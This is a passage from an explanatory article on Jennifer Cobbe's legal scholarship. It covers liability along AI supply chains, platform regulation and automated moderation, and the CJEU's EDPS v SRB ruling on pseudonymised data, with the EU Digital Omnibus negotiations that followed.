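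A review in Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend new work, calls the paper "excellent" but points out that the law has dealt with complicated groups of defendants before. One example is joint and several liability, under which an injured person can claim the full amount from any responsible company. That company can then try to recover a share from the others. The review also mentions product liability and enterprise liability, which place the cost of harm on a product's makers or on the business as a whole.

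These older rules would help with part of the problem. Under joint and several liability, the student could claim from the exam firm without tracing the rest of the chain. But if the firm's contract prevented it from recovering anything from the provider, the smallest company would pay for the largest one's mistake. The law would have to override such contracts to reach the result Cobbe wants. Hacker and Holweg argue that a business that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. However, the directive mainly covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would probably not help someone who missed an exam.

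The reviewer also warns that rules aimed at dominant companies may entrench them, because they have the money to comply and the influence to shape the rules. This is a serious objection to Cobbe's call for intervention, but how strong it is depends on the rule. The largest companies would benefit if every company that offered an AI model had to meet the same expensive requirements, but a rule that applied only to companies above a certain size would not add to a new competitor's costs.

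Financial regulators are already trying something similar. Reed and colleagues describe EU rules that treat banks' technology suppliers as critical infrastructure, and expect Britain to designate major AI providers as critical suppliers to finance by the end of 2026. Those providers would then have duties like those of the financial firms that depend on them. This is probably closest to what Cobbe has in mind, but it would not help the exam firm or the university.

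Reed and colleagues draw on both the 2021 article and the 2023 paper, and argue that AI agents make the problem worse. An agent can choose its own tools and call on other AI systems while it works, so the business using it may not know in advance which companies will be involved. Reed and colleagues would still hold that business mainly responsible, but they think rules aimed only at users are unlikely to work. As a modest start, they suggest that regulators issue guidance on what information businesses should get from their suppliers.

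## What does she say about data, platforms and corporate power?

Cobbe thinks law helps create technology companies' power over data, as well as limiting it. For example, in 2026 she argued that the CJEU's reading of the definition of personal data lets some companies profit from information about people without having to follow data protection law.

### How law helps to make a market in data

Companies need law to make money from data. A firm that collects information about shoppers uses contracts to license it to advertisers, and trade secrets law to stop a departing employee from taking it to a competitor. Cobbe's University of Cambridge profile describes this as law's "constitutive role in informational capitalism". Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, wrote a 2019 book on the same theme, *Between Truth and Power*.

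If law helped to build the market as well as restrain companies, reformers should look for more than gaps that legislators could fill with another rule. Some existing rules may be part of the problem, and adding new ones on top of them may achieve little.

### From surveillance to platforms

Cobbe wrote about corporate power for openDemocracy in her early years at Cambridge. In one article, on surveillance, she complained of an internet built for corporations, political parties and the state's security demands. She discussed companies and the state together, as she had in her doctorate.

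The other article was about a report by British MPs on "fake news". It objected that the MPs had largely ignored platforms such as Google and YouTube, as well as "surveillance capitalism", a business model in which companies collect data about people's behaviour to predict and influence it. The article warned that these omissions could send regulation in the wrong direction. That worry seems reasonable, because a platform that earns money by holding people's attention will still have a reason to promote sensational stories after removing false ones.

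Cobbe then wrote several academic articles about platforms. "Regulating Recommending" (2019), written with Singh, is about rules for recommender systems, the software platforms use to choose what each user sees next. A platform may not have made a video, but it chooses who sees it, so a regulator could make rules about recommendations without deciding which videos people may post. In 2020 she and four co-authors wrote about Facebook, Twitter and Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which required large platforms to remove plainly illegal posts quickly and publish reports on how they handled complaints.

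In her 2021 article "Algorithmic Censorship by Social Platforms: Power and Resistance", Cobbe argues that automated moderation can give a platform much more control over what people say to each other. Human moderators mostly see the posts that users report, but software can check every post and private message. Users resist in small ways, such as by misspelling words they expect a filter to catch. However, no platform could employ enough people to read everything, and software can remove some abuse before anyone sees it.

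The software also makes mistakes that affect some groups more than others. In the same year, Cobbe co-wrote a paper on reducing racial dialect bias in the detection of harmful tweets. A filter that misclassifies a dialect as abuse can silence many of the people who speak that dialect.

### Comments without names

Data protection law applies only to personal data, meaning information about a person who has been or could be identified. Names and addresses clearly qualify. Pseudonymised data, in which an organisation replaces names with codes and keeps a key linking each code to a person, is harder to classify.

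In *EU Court of Justice Issues Landmark Judgment on Concept of "Personal Data"*, the law firm Sidley describes two schools of thought on whether coded data is personal data. Suppose a hospital sends coded blood samples to a laboratory and keeps the key. On the absolute approach, the samples are personal data for the laboratory because a known third party, the hospital, has the key. On the relative approach, whether they are personal data depends on how the laboratory could identify the patients and how likely it is to do so. According to *Singling out people without knowing their names* (2025), the joint working party of Europe's data protection regulators suggested in 2007 that a relative approach could suit medical research, then clearly chose the absolute approach in 2014.

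The Court of Justice of the EU addressed the question in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked for comments from people affected by the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to Deloitte for analysis. Only the SRB could match the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, received five complaints that the SRB had not told people it would share their comments with anyone else.

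The EDPS found against the SRB, but a lower EU court annulled that decision in 2023. The CJEU then overturned the lower court's ruling. *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains that the CJEU sent the case back for a decision on a remaining argument about good administration.

The CJEU held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal "in all cases and for every person". The comments could be personal data for the SRB but not for Deloitte, if Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the people who wrote them. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because the court judged that duty from the SRB's point of view at the time it collected the comments.

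Both sides of the debate say the ruling supports them. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law* (Chiara, 2025) states one reading in its title, and that reading fits what the court wrote about recipients. The digital rights network EDRi, in *When data relate to us*, places the case in a line of rulings that resisted attempts to narrow the definition of personal data. This reading fits what the court wrote about the sender's duties.

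### Who falls outside the law

In *A relative mess* (June 2026), Cobbe argues that the CJEU's approach fails when data passes through many companies. She says it systematically excludes some companies in a supply chain from data protection law. This allows what she calls "shadow processing", in which companies build up data about people speculatively and extract value from it with "effective legal immunity".

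In a hypothetical example, a sleep-tracking company replaces its users' names with codes, keeps the key, and sells their bedtimes and heart rates to an analytics firm. The firm uses the data to train a model that predicts heart disease, then sells the model to an insurer. The sleep-tracking company has to follow data protection law because it can identify its users, and so does the insurer, because it knows who is applying for a policy. But the analytics firm cannot tell whose heart rates it has, so it may have no duties under that law, in which case a user could not require it to disclose or delete anything.

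The gap exists only if the firm analyses the data for its own purposes. If it analysed the data on the app's instructions, it would be a processor. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, issued draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. According to *Anonymisation After SRB*, under the draft, whether a processor's data is personal depends on the controller's perspective, so the sleep data would still be personal. A company that uses data for its own purposes normally has more duties than a processor, but in this case it might have none.

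Cobbe objects that this leaves shadow processing to be governed by private law, which she considers unsuitable. The app's contract could forbid the analytics firm from identifying anyone or reselling the data. But users could not normally enforce a contract between two companies, and the app company would have little reason to sue a paying customer.

She also argues that the CJEU's interpretation operates retrospectively and leaves many parties uncertain of their legal position. For example, the analytics firm might train and sell the model, then buy a second set of data that lets it match the codes to people. The sleep data would then become personal data for the firm.

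Cobbe wants a "contextual and pluralistic" interpretation that better accounts for how many parties now process the same data. In the sleep app's case, this would presumably mean considering what all three companies together can do with the data, not just whether the analytics firm could find a name.

Supporters of the relative approach also appeal to context. *Context Is Not a Loophole* defends the ruling on the grounds that whether someone is identifiable must depend on the circumstances. They disagree with Cobbe about which circumstances count. The relative approach focuses on what the company holding the data could realistically find out, but Cobbe thinks this misses how companies work together.

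"Immunity" may be too strong for what the CJEU allows. If the app also sold each phone's location, the analytics firm could probably work out where each user slept, and a court might well treat the data as personal. In *Breyer* (2016), the CJEU held that a website operator's record of visitors' IP addresses could be personal data because the operator might have a legal way to get the visitors' names, which only their internet providers knew. Still, a firm that bought only heart rates and bedtimes, and took care never to learn more, could probably stay outside data protection law. Cobbe seems right that this gives companies a reason to arrange their business this way.

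### The case for judging each company separately

Supporters of the relative approach think a company's duties should match the risk it creates. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, argues that data protection rules no longer fit the harms they are meant to prevent if they apply where nobody could realistically identify anyone. It cites a European Commission estimate that compliance costs about €5 billion a year.

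ICLE also warns that data protection could become a "law of everything". Somebody could connect almost any information to a person, including the electricity readings from a block of flats. If all of it counted as personal data for everyone who held it, regulators would have far more companies to supervise and less time for the dangerous ones.

Legal certainty is a weaker argument for the relative approach. Looking only at a company's own abilities should make the law easier to follow, because a company can usually work out what it could find out for itself, but not what every other organisation has on file. But *A landmark ruling without a sequel* lists several questions that the CJEU left open, including whose abilities matter and how to divide responsibility along chains of controllers and processors. Cobbe asks much the same questions about supply chains.

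Medical research is a difficult case for Cobbe's alternative. A cancer laboratory that receives coded samples is much like the analytics firm, since each uses the data for its own purposes and neither knows any names. A test based on the whole chain might bring both under the law. The test could instead depend on what each does with the data, but then the laboratory might not know whether the law applied until it had settled on a use.

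A narrower rule could deal with part of the problem. Britain already makes it a crime, subject to some defences, to re-identify people from such data without the consent of the controller that removed the names. Public authorities can enforce this law, unlike a private contract. But such a rule would not stop the analytics firm from profiting from data about people who have no say in it, which is a large part of Cobbe's complaint.

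### The fight over the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a relative test to the definition of personal data. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus package but separate from the amendment that postponed parts of the AI Act. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person, and a later recipient's ability to do so would not by itself change that. So even if the analytics firm planned to pass its data to someone who could name the users, the data might fall outside the law while the firm held it.

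The Commission also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymised data is no longer personal for certain organisations. Some member states doubted that the new definition reflected the CJEU's rulings correctly, according to a paper from the Council of the EU, which represents their governments. The EDPB and the EDPS also objected, saying that a definition should set out "what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported in *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition of personal data*. By late February 2026, the Council's draft had dropped both the new definition and the Commission's proposed power.

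This disappointed supporters of the relative approach. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) complained that the Council was giving more power over the law's meaning to the regulators whose broad readings had made reform necessary.

The idea came back in a different form in September. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reports that a new draft left the general definition alone but added that pseudonymised data is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual.

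On 21 October 2026 the governments agreed their negotiating position, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. It keeps the current definition of personal data. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that it also adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone counts as identifiable. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), Rudl (2026) says the definition only appears unchanged, because the new pseudonymisation rules are meant to make it easier to train AI.

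The law has not changed yet. Rudl reported that the European Parliament should agree its own position in February 2027, and negotiations can start only after that. At present, Cobbe can ask the CJEU to interpret the definition differently in a later case. She will have a harder task if the final law includes the September wording, because judges have much less freedom to depart from an explicit rule.

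### Supply chains and global governance

Cobbe returned to supply chains in August 2026 with a chapter called "Governance and interdependence in data-driven supply chains". It appears in *Global Governance by Data* (2026), an open-access book about how AI and data are changing how institutions understand and govern global problems, from migration to war. Cohen also wrote a chapter, on platforms and data infrastructure. Cobbe, Veale and Singh had already described interdependence as one of the main features of AI supply chains in their 2023 paper, which was mostly about companies. The new book also covers border control, environmental monitoring and governments' use of prediction tools.
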